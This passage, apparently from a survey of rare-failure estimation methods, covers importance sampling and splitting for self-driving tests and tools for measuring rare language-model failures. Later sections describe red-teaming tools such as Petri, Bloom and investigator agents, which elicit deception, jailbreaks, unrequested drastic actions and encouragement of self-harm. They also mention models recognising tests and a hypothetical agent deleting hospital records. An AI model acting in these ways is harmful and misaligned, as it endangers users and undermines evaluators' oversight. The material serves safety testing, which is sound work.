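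O'Kelly and colleagues compared importance sampling with plain sampling for two driving systems at four danger thresholds each, and importance sampling gave the lower estimate in seven of the eight cases. Most of the differences were within the margin of error, but two were about 2.5 standard errors. The eight comparisons are not independent, because the four thresholds for each system share the same simulations. Still, importance sampling would produce this pattern if it missed some failures. The pattern was visible only because even the rarest event, with a probability of about one in 80,000, was common enough for plain sampling to provide a check.

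### Changing one vehicle at a time

Importance sampling gets harder as the number of altered quantities grows. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, explain why with a lower limit on the variance of a single run:

variance ≥ p² × (exp(D) − 1)

Here D is the KL divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one. If the quantities are independent, their divergences add up, so the limit grows exponentially with the number of quantities. If the divergence is 0.1 for each quantity, reaching a relative error of 10% takes at least 172 runs with 10 quantities, 2.2 million with 100, and almost 50 billion with 200.

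Feng and colleagues therefore changed the vehicles' natural behaviour as little as possible. In 2018, crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of fatal crash injuries in the US, so one vehicle behaving badly at a critical moment is usually enough to cause an accident. The others can behave naturally, so the probabilities of their behaviour are the same under f and g and cancel out of the importance weight.

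On the simulated highway, every vehicle around the car under test made one of 33 manoeuvres each second: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. The natural probabilities came from Michigan recordings of highway driving in dry daylight. The simulator multiplied each manoeuvre's natural probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash, then added up these products for each vehicle and picked the vehicle with the highest total. It drew that vehicle's next manoeuvre from the natural distribution with probability ε, and otherwise chose each manoeuvre with probability proportional to its product. With ε at 0.5, no single manoeuvre can have an importance weight above 2, but the weights of several altered manoeuvres in one run multiply, so the run's weight can be higher.

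The crash chances came from surrogate models, which are simple stand-ins for the car under test. If a surrogate is inaccurate, the estimate remains unbiased in principle but takes more runs. Feng and colleagues tested two cars, one that followed standard rules for keeping distance and changing lanes, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Compared with plain sampling in the same simulator, importance sampling reduced the number of 400-metre runs about 500-fold for the first car and about 6,000-fold for the second, by changing less than 2% of the surrounding vehicles' manoeuvres.

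### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 method used a formula to decide when a vehicle should make a dangerous maneuver. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) replaced the formula with a trained neural network. The network's reward is derived directly from the variance of the estimate, so a higher reward means a more efficient test.

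Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this kind of task because no crash was possible in nearly all of the training data. Dense reinforcement learning discards the moments when no crash is possible and links the critical ones together. In a simpler task, where the surrounding traffic was trained to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

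The table compares the number of runs needed in both studies to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. These numbers do not include training the traffic.

| Test | Natural traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, rule-based car on a highway | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 |
| 2021, trained car on a highway | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 |
| 2023, two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 |
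| 2023, roundabout in Germany | 8.91 million | 3,760 | about 2,400 |

These figures are better evidence for importance sampling than a comparison with miles on real roads, because both columns are counts of the same kind of simulated run. Feng and colleagues also checked for missed failures in both studies by running enough plain simulations, 234 million in one 2023 experiment, to compare each type of crash separately. The reweighted rates matched the plain simulation rates within the margin of error. Few testers can run enough simulations for this check, and those who can have less need for importance sampling.

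In one experiment in the 2023 paper, the proposal network learned from traffic that it controlled itself. The number of crashes rose steadily during training, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Training on data from a fixed, separate policy avoided the problem. A proposal that produces many crashes can still be a poor one, because it may produce only a few kinds of crash.

The researchers then tested a real Lincoln sedan running open-source self-driving software on two test tracks, while virtual vehicles around it followed the trained policy. They report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across all their experiments.

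These crash rates apply only to the traffic in the simulator. Feng and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that they had not varied the weather or anything else that affects what a car perceives. Importance sampling can make a situation more common only if the original distribution contains it, so no choice of proposal distribution would have revealed Waymo's school bus fault on a simulated highway without school buses.

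Later work deals mainly with cars that differ from their surrogates. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test to such a car, and *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) also adapts the surrogates. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that mixes real and virtual vehicles and makes the traffic more aggressive when the car under test performs well. Such a test can find a car's limits quickly, but turning its results into a crash rate requires importance weights.

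### A bound that errs on the safe side

To address the problem of missed failures, Arief and colleagues developed Deep-PrAE, a method that aims to estimate an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. The bound may be higher than the true probability but should not be lower.

It starts from "dominating points", each of which is the most likely failure in its part of the space of situations. In the two-sided example, they are 5 and −5. For normally distributed inputs, a mixture of bell curves centred at all the dominating points is an efficient proposal, but leaving one out can cause the hidden underestimate.

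To avoid leaving out any situation that causes a crash, Arief and colleagues assume that danger increases in a known direction. If a situation causes a crash, so does any situation that is at least as extreme in every respect. This means that if a car copes with one situation, it also copes with every milder one. Suppose tests vary only in how hard the car ahead brakes and how slippery the road is. If the car doesn't crash in one test, then under this assumption it won't crash in any test with both gentler braking and better grip.

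The first stage of Deep-PrAE runs simulations and uses them to rule out failure in as many situations as it can. It treats every other situation, tested or not, as a possible failure. A neural network then draws a smoother boundary around all of these possible failures, which reduces the number of dominating points. The second stage finds those points and uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of the region inside the boundary. Since this region contains every real failure, its probability is an upper bound on the probability of failure. A poor neural network makes the bound looser but does not invalidate it.

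Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE on a problem with two dominating points and a known answer. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of the points and underestimated the probability by about half, although its reported relative error was usually below 5%. A form of splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more likely steps, gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. The bounds from Deep-PrAE always contained the true value.

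Arief and colleagues also simulated a car following another for 60 seconds, with 15 random changes in the leading car's acceleration. Plain sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs, so there was no known crash rate to compare the estimates with. The bounds were consistent with each other, and the estimates from the single bell curve and from splitting again appeared too low. In one setting, they calculate that Deep-PrAE would need about 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses the same approach for vehicle tests with many uncertain quantities.

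The guarantee depends on the assumption about danger, which held only approximately in the car-following test. Where the assumption fails, Arief and colleagues suggest translating the situations into a form in which it holds, but leave this to future work. The tester also has to know which direction is dangerous. In the two-sided example, a tester who believes only high values cause failures would test only positive numbers. The method would then give a sound upper bound on the chance of a value above 5, but a tight bound would be only about half the true failure probability.

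## Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure without the altered distribution that importance sampling needs, in which failures are common. Finding such a distribution can take more runs than the test itself. In splitting, the tester runs the system on ordinary situations, keeps the runs that came closest to failing, starts new runs from variations of them, and repeats this until many runs fail. Multiplying the fractions of runs kept at each stage gives the failure probability.

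*Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. Au and Beck published a version called subset simulation in 2001. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers have used it for more than two decades to study how reliable structures are.

### The product formula

Suppose that a simulated car hits a pedestrian once in a million drives. A car that hits someone must first come within a metre of them, and before that within two metres, so each event contains the next. For any chain of nested events F1, F2 and so on up to the failure Fm:

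P(Fm) = P(F1) × P(F2 given F1) × … × P(Fm given Fm−1)

If a failure takes six steps, and each step happens in a tenth of the runs that reach the one before it, the failure happens in about one run in a million. Each step is easy to measure, because about 100 of every 1,000 runs that reach one step go on to the next.

The tester doesn't know in advance which distances mark off a tenth of the runs, so the runs themselves set the levels:

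1. Run the system in 1,000 ordinary situations and give each run a severity score, such as how close the car came to the pedestrian.
2. Keep the 100 most severe runs. The score of the mildest one becomes the first level.
3. Make a small random change to a kept situation and run it again. If the new run still reaches the level, continue from it. If not, count the old run once more. Carry on until there are 1,000 runs at or above the level.
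4. Keep the 100 most severe of these, and repeat until at least a tenth of the runs are failures.

If the tester has passed five levels and 100 of the last 1,000 runs are collisions, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 100/1,000, or one in a million.

The changes in step 3 must preserve the original distribution. If rain is ten times rarer than dry weather, the tester must accept a change from dry to wet only a tenth as often as the reverse. Otherwise unusual situations become too common among the runs, and the fractions no longer estimate the true probabilities. The standard technique is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples through a long series of small random changes.

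When the system itself behaves randomly, the tester can also restart a run partway through. With a language model, this means keeping the first part of an answer and letting the model write a new ending.

### What six steps cost

If 100 of 1,000 independent runs survive a step, the estimated chance of surviving it has a relative error of √(0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)), or about 9.5%. The squares of independent relative errors add up, so the product of six such estimates has a relative error of √6 × 9.5%, or about 23%. Plain sampling needs about 18.5 million runs for the same precision.

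| Failure probability | Steps of one in ten | Runs with splitting | Relative error | Plain runs for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 16% | 37,000 |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 6,000 | 23% | 18.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | 9,000 | 28% | 12 billion |

These errors apply only if all the runs are independent, but variations of the same run resemble each other. If the 1,000 runs at each later step carry only as much information as 250 independent ones, the error in estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate rises from 23% to 43%. Plain sampling would still need about 5 million runs to get the error down to 43%.

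A worse problem arises when failures have two separate causes. The runs heading for failure from one cause can die out by chance, or because the score rises more slowly on that route. Repeating the whole test from fresh runs reveals chance losses, since the estimates will disagree, but not a score that favours the same cause every time. Splitting underestimated the failure probability in Arief and colleagues' test with two dominating points.

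### Failures that come without warning

The ideal score for an unfinished run is the probability that it will end in failure. Nobody knows that probability, but Liu and colleagues point out in their work on Weighted Ensemble sampling that a usable score only has to separate runs with different chances of failure.

For an agent that might delete a hospital's records, the score could rise when the agent opens the live database, again when it gets permission to change the database, and again when it writes a command that deletes something. This works if most deletions pass through these stages.

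Suppose a second fault also deletes the records once in a million runs, with no earlier sign. The true failure rate is then two in a million. A test with six steps takes about 5,500 new runs, because each later batch of 1,000 includes the 100 kept runs. The second fault has a 99.5% chance of never appearing in these new runs, in which case the estimate will be about one in a million, half the true rate. If the fault appears among the first 1,000 runs, that run gets the top score, is kept in every round, and can push the estimate to several hundred times the true rate.

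Splitting therefore offers almost no advantage over plain sampling for sudden failures. The concentrated system described earlier fails this way if prompts similar to the bad one are no more dangerous than others. A score can also measure the wrong danger. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without a known collision, so those drives could easily have looked uneventful on a score for near-collisions.

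### Splitting compared with importance sampling

Unlike importance sampling, splitting keeps the original distribution and changes only which runs the tester continues. The tester therefore corrects the estimate using the fraction of runs kept at each level instead of an importance weight. This avoids calculating a run's probability under two distributions, and it avoids the enormous weights that importance sampling can give to runs its proposal distribution almost never produces. However, the tester needs a way to vary or restart runs and has to finish each step before starting the next.

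Sequential Monte Carlo is the wider family of methods that move a population of samples through a series of distributions. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) describes splitting as the member of this family with hard barriers, where a run either reaches the level or drops out. The paper's own method instead weights each run by how close it comes to failure. A failed run counts fully, and a run that stays a distance d short of failure is weighted by exp(−βd). At β = 0 every run counts fully, which gives the original distribution. As β grows, near misses count for less, until effectively only failures remain. A run one unit short of failure counts 37% as much as a failure at β = 1 and less than 1% as much at β = 5.

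Where the simulator can supply gradients, which measure how the safety score responds to a small change in each input, the method uses them to push runs towards failure instead of changing runs at random. It then estimates the probability of failure by multiplying the ratios between neighbouring distributions, which is accurate only if neighbours overlap. Adding more distributions increases the overlap but takes more simulations, so Sinha and colleagues train a neural network to reshape the distributions until they overlap better.

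They applied the method to a formally verified system under changed conditions, to rocket design, and to a comparison of two learned approaches to autonomous navigation. They report that it outperformed competing techniques. The method requires a simulator and, like importance sampling, a known distribution of situations, so it cannot find failures outside that distribution.

### Scores that a program can read off an answer

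Splitting is harder in practice with language models because a tester can't change a word slightly, as they can with a car's speed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* deals with this by applying splitting to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) instead of its text, so the tester needs access to the activations.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RARETRAP, a method that needs only the model's answers. RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into a 40-token prompt. The formula uses numerical representations of tokens from a second, often smaller model, so small changes to the random numbers swap some tokens for others. RARETRAP then runs subset simulation, scoring each answer either by its length, with failure usually set at 20,000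 tokens, or by how repetitive it is.

In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Of the last 1,000 runs, 335 reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated failure rate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs. Plain sampling would have found about one failure in that many runs. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was about one in 76. In nearly all of these failures, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance and the model returned no visible text.

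The estimates from as few as 200 evaluations mentioned in the paper's abstract did not use splitting. Eshra and colleagues stopped and reported the observed failure rate if at least 20 of the first 200 ordinary runs failed, which happened in 16 of 40 tests on ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The other tests took 1,900 to 3,700 runs.

Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against plain sampling in four settings. The average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% confidence interval in each. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons, and they warn that tied scores can bias the result. For example, if 150 of 1,000 runs share the top score, the method still records a step of one in ten.

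The paper cautions against reading the results as failure rates in deployment, because the prompts are artificial strings of tokens. For one model, using a different model to build the prompts changed the estimated rate of runaway answers from 55% to 0.9%. The provider's safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) held the prompt fixed and studied the model's own randomness. They asked how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. They scored the text with a standard readability index based on word and sentence length. In a second experiment, the score was the log-probability the model assigned to its text.

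The procedure cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to its score. Its preference for extreme scores increases over ten stages. This staged approach resembles splitting, but the final estimate comes from reweighting the samples from all the stages, as in importance sampling.

Dorman and colleagues compared the results with those from about 4.2 million ordinary completions, which took a similar amount of generated text. Their method reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. Because plain sampling can't check estimates that small, they compared them with estimates from half as many steps. Some of the most extreme estimates changed by nearly their own size, and the researchers think they are probably right to within an order of magnitude. Many of the hardest texts were gibberish that repeated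 one syllable dozens of times.

Length and readability change gradually. Dorman and colleagues expect more difficulty with properties that nearly all answers lack, for which a tester would first have to build a substitute measure that changes more gradually.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

Weighted Ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from a 1996 method for simulating proteins, also holds the prompt fixed. It pauses a batch of answers at intervals, sorts them into groups, and generates about the same number of continuations from each group. Suppose 98 of 100 partial answers look harmless and 2 look risky. The method generates 50 continuations from each group. Each continuation from the harmless group has a weight of 0.98/50, and each from the risky group has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If 5 continuations from the risky group end in failure and none from the harmless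 group do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping. Whether it is useful depends on the score. They tested this on a small model that wrote a toxic ending to one children's story about once in 80,000 tries, with 14,336 samples per test and 40 repetitions:

| How the method grouped partial answers | Tests with an estimate of zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
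|---|---|---|
| At random | 91% | 0.18 |
| By toxicity score | 6% | 0.38 |
| By the model's activations first, then by toxicity score | 3% | 2.16 |

The toxicity score alone did worse than plain sampling. It measures how toxic the text already is, and a story that will turn toxic may begin like any other. The model's activations can contain earlier signs of what will follow, so the best version first groups answers with similar activations and switches to the toxicity score later.

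An improvement by a factor of about two is far below the factor of thousands in the ideal calculation. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of a single estimate was about 1.6 times the probability being estimated. The reference value is also uncertain because it comes from 1,048,576 plain samples, which at this rate means only 13 toxic stories and a relative error of about 28%.

The team also tried harmful requests on larger models, using 10,000 plain samples per prompt as the reference. For Llama-3.1-8B, failure rates in three categories of harm were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for plain sampling to measure. The average estimates for these categories were off by 14 to 26% with the combined score and by 32 to 61% with the harm score alone.

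Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that failures became about six times as common, then reused the old samples. The combined scores stayed within about 2% of the new reference. Estimates from two methods that had learned to produce the original failures were off by about 60%, because those methods had rarely sampled the milder ones.

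### Learning the score

A tester can also train a model to supply the missing score. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses learned "twist" functions to steer a partial answer towards the target event. In Liu and colleagues' story test, this method's estimates varied more than those from plain sampling would have, although Liu and colleagues developed a rival method. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, an August 2026 paper by four of the same five researchers, combines twists with a series of levels. The Weighted Ensemble paper places it among the methods that learn an altered distribution for a fixed prompt.

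The main obstacle is a lack of training data. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on physical simulations, notes that ordinary runs contain almost no examples of a rare event. Its solution is to start from the rare state, let the system relax back to normal, and learn from those paths in reverse. A language model generates text only forwards, so the method does not carry over directly.

Wang and colleagues take the score from a judge model instead. SCARCE feeds each answer to Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, and measures how far the judge's activations lie in the direction of known failures. Its levels therefore lead to a region of high scores, and not exactly to jailbreaks. A correction from labelled examples converts one probability into the other:

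P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. The correction depends on the kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of jailbreak, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and a new correction reduced the error to 2.9%.

For the original attacks, the average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The failures were also rare only because the researchers multiplied the attacks' success rate, 5 to 25%, by an assumed share of hostile users, such as one in 1,000. A firmer check used images of handwritten digits, with a million plain samples per image. Plain sampling gave an average error rate of 0.40% for the image classifier, and SCARCE's estimate was close. Conventional subset simulation gave 0.96%, which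 Wang and colleagues attribute to a badly set threshold.

They also prove that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is less than 20 times the true value for the levels used. This holds no matter when the tester stops, provided that the estimates at each level are not too high on average. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, and an underestimate is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

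## Searching for failures with adversarial scenarios

Importance sampling and splitting both estimate the probability of failure. Adversarial scenario generation searches automatically for situations in which a system fails, and it often produces only an example. An example is enough for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, and a good search can find one in far fewer runs than random testing. But the example does not show how common the failure is unless the tester also knows how often such situations arise.

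### Three validation tasks

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the word "disturbance" for anything in a system's surroundings that the tester can change, such as a pedestrian's next step or the noise in a sensor. They distinguish three tasks:

- Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail.
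- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability, according to a model of how often each disturbance occurs.
- Failure probability estimation measures how often the system fails when disturbances occur with their natural frequencies.

Falsification, the search for any failure, doesn't need a probability model, but finding the most likely failure and estimating the total probability of failure do. The most likely failure may account for only a small share of that total. Suppose a car fails in one situation that arises once in 100,000 drives, and in 1,000 other situations that each arise once in a million drives. The first situation is the most likely failure, but the others together arise once in 1,000 drives and cause about 99% of the failures.

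The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) brings validation methods from several fields into one framework. It covers systems in aviation, driving, finance and healthcare.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues developed it for aircraft collision avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A typical failure for these systems is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

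The method treats the tester as an agent that acts against the system in a simulator:

1. At each time step, the tester chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by the other aircraft.
2. The simulator moves forward one step, and the system under test reacts.
3. The tester receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. This is close to zero for an ordinary disturbance and strongly negative for a bizarre one.
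4. The run ends when the system fails or time runs out. If time runs out, the tester loses a further λ points.
5. A learning or search algorithm repeats this many times and favours the choices that led to high total rewards.

Probabilities multiply along a sequence of events, so their logarithms add. The total reward for a run that ends in failure is therefore the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, and the failure with the highest reward is the most likely one.

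The search algorithm is often reinforcement learning. According to Corso and colleagues, it can handle long runs and randomness in the simulator, but it can need many runs and its training can be brittle. Testers can also add a reward for near misses, usually based on the smallest distance between the vehicles, so that the algorithm can learn before it finds its first collision.

### Why plausibility has to count

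Koren and colleagues later applied adaptive stress testing to cars. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) tested a rule-based driving policy at a pedestrian crosswalk and at a T-intersection with several vehicles.

An example at a crosswalk shows why the reward includes probability. Suppose a car approaches at 30 miles per hour and needs about 15 metres to stop, and the tester controls a pedestrian. The easiest way to cause a crash is to make the pedestrian run out 5 metres ahead of the car. No car could avoid that collision, so finding it doesn't help engineers improve the car.

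The table compares that crash with an uneventful crossing and a more informative crash, in which the pedestrian steps off the kerb, stops, and then walks on just as the car speeds up again. The probabilities are invented, and λ is 100.

| What the pedestrian does | Probability | Crash | Reward without plausibility | Reward with plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses well ahead of the car | 1 in 2 | No | −100 | −100.7 |
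| Runs out 5 metres ahead | 1 in 10 million | Yes | 0 | −16.1 |
| Steps out, stops, walks on | 1 in 50,000 | Yes | 0 | −10.8 |

Without the plausibility term, both crashes earn the same reward, and the algorithm will probably settle on the one that is easier to find. Adding the term gives the crash with the hesitating pedestrian the higher reward. The three steps in that sequence have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, whose natural logarithms are −2.3, −4.6 and −3.9.

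The penalty for not failing must also be large enough. If λ were only 5, the uneventful crossing would earn −5.7, more than either crash, so the tester would learn not to cause crashes.

A plausible crash can still be unavoidable, because people sometimes step into the road too late for a car to stop. Testers therefore sometimes add rules about how other road users behave. Corso and colleagues cite work by Qin and colleagues that penalises disturbances outside a set of constraints, which can keep the surrounding drivers within traffic law. This makes the car's own mistakes easier to see, but real drivers speed and run red lights, and testers can't learn how the car copes with them if all the simulated traffic obeys the law.

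### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

When a well-trained agent almost never fails, its recorded failures are too few to guide a search for more. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, solved this problem for two simulated agents by learning from the failures of their earlier, weaker versions.

An agent fails much more often during training than afterwards, and its developers can record those failures without running extra tests. Uesato and colleagues used the records to train a predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from the starting situation, the stage of training and, where relevant, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

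The method works if the situations that were hard for the weak agent are also the hardest for the strong one. It can work even if the predicted failure probabilities are all far too high, because the tester mainly needs to rank situations by risk.

In the first test, an agent drove a car in a racing simulator. Each starting situation was a track shape described by 12 numbers, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the second, an agent had to keep a simulated human body standing from a given starting pose, and falling counted as a failure.

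To search for a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this with new draws until the agent failed. Every candidate came from the ordinary distribution of tracks or poses, so the search could not produce an impossible track.

The same predictor can help estimate the failure probability. The tester draws ordinary situations, keeps the riskier ones more often, and corrects for this with importance weights. The best probability of keeping a situation is proportional to the square root of its failure probability, because the outcome is partly random even when the situation is fixed. If the system fails 100 times as often in one kind of situation as in another, the tester should oversample the riskier kind by a factor of 10.

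In the table, the search figures are medians over five agents, so the savings do not exactly match the ratios of the rows above them. The estimation figures are for estimates that fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
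| Saving in runs | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Saving in time, including training the predictor | 27-fold | 61-fold |
| Runs to estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving in runs | 14-fold | 34-fold |

Random testing of the humanoid needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more runs than the agent's entire training used. The predictor reduced the number of runs much less for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to include every common kind. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million ordinary driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs. This is good evidence that the predictor did not overlook a large group of failures in these two tests.

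They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in its training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the researchers couldn't rank them. Using tests guided by the predictor, they found a version more than three times as reliable. Although average reward usually improves steadily during training in such systems, reliability did not, and choosing the final version would not have produced a reliable agent.

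The method does not work if the strong agent fails in new ways. Uesato and colleagues had a similar problem with a simpler search, which replayed the situations in which the agent had failed during training. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations but still fell in others. The guided test would likewise have missed Waymo's school bus fault, because earlier software releases would have provided no examples of it. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside the guided test, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

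### Petri

A language-model agent's situation consists of a conversation, a set of tools and whatever those tools return. A short list of numbers can't describe all of this, so developers use other language models to write the scenarios.

Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. It uses three models: an auditor, a target (the model under test) and a judge. The auditor starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. It then plays the user, simulates the results of the target's tool calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. The judge scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

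Petri does not model how often each situation occurs. Its nearest equivalent to a plausibility reward is a classifier that Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced, mainly to make it harder for the target to recognise the test. The classifier checks each of the auditor's moves and triggers a rewrite if one seems unrealistic. This can remove absurd scenarios, but it cannot distinguish a situation that arises every hour from one that arises once in ten years.

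Making the scenarios more realistic also made the results harder to interpret. Several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among more mundane material. A lower score may therefore mean that the test presented fewer clear opportunities.

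Version 2.0 had 181 seed instructions. Anthropic ran each one with two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is "largely arbitrary". For example, if a model scores 0.5 for deception on every seed that gives it a reason to deceive and 0 on the rest, its average is about 0.05 with 18 such seeds out of 181, but about 0.25 with 90.

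Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026, alongside the release of version 3.0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The new version has an add-on for testing coding agents inside the software that developers use, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the target receives its real system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tool definitions. The auditor can still write the user's messages, simulate most tool results and rewrite the background information that the software inserts. This makes the agent's setup realistic, but a person or a model still chooses the situations.

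### Bloom

Petri explores many kinds of behaviour, whereas *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one kind that a researcher has already chosen. Bloom has four stages. A model first analyses a description of the behaviour, then generates scenarios that might bring it out. Another model acts out each scenario with the target, and a judge scores the behaviour from 1 to 10.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. It differs from the elicitation probability of a single query because it averages over all the scenarios Bloom generated. Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Some scenarios produced the behaviour almost every time, some almost never, and the rest varied widely between runs.

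Bloom was tested on models instructed to behave in ten odd ways, each compared with the same model without the instructions. It distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one. The best judge model's scores also agreed well with human scores on 40 transcripts, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

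These checks support comparisons between models, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true prevalence of the behaviours. The measured rate also depends on which model acts out the scenarios. For one of the odd behaviours, the altered and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, compared with about 6 points when other models did.

The current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, generates seed instructions and a scoring guide from the description, then runs them through Petri. It comes with more than 20 ready-made behaviours.

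### Investigator agents

Petri and Bloom normally use general-purpose models as auditors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trains models specifically to find prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, reward such an investigator for three things:

- The target is likely to give the chosen answer.
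- The prompts are diverse, so the investigator does not keep repeating a single trick.
- The prompts are fluent, meaning that a language model considers them likely text.

Fluency does the job that the probability of a disturbance does in adaptive stress testing. When all three parts have equal weight, the ideal investigator produces each prompt in proportion to:

(probability of the prompt as text) × (probability of the chosen answer given that prompt)

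This has the same form as the ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling, but the first factor comes from a language model, not from records of what users write. It can therefore be high for a fluent prompt that no user ever sends.

The investigator succeeded on 100% of the harmful requests in one test set with the model Llama-3.1 8B, and had an 85% success rate at producing hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact). These figures measure how well the investigator finds prompts that cause failures, not how often users' questions lead to hallucinations.

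Very rare behaviours again provide too little signal for training. Schwettmann's talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes Transluce's solution, which is to sample answers from a second model that produces the behaviour more readily. From these samples, the researchers calculate the "propensity bound", a lower bound on how strongly the target model tends to show the behaviour, and use it as a smoother reward. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which profiles the lab, investigator models trained this way found ordinary-seeming prompts that led several open-weight models to encourage self-harm.

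The table summarises what each tool changes and what it reports.

| Tool | What it varies | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | The user's messages, system prompt, tools and tool results | Scores for many kinds of behaviour |
| Petri Dish | The user's messages, tool results and inserted background information | Similar scores for a coding agent in its real software |
| Petri Bloom | Scenarios generated from a description of one behaviour | How often and how strongly that behaviour appears |
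| Investigator agents | The wording of the prompt | Prompts that produce a chosen behaviour |

### "We found a failure, so it is common"

A verified failure proves that the system can fail, but it is little evidence of how often, because the search was designed to make failures frequent. In Uesato and colleagues' humanoid test, the search typically found a fall within 33 runs. Taking one in 33 as the failure rate would have overstated it by a factor of about 3,000.

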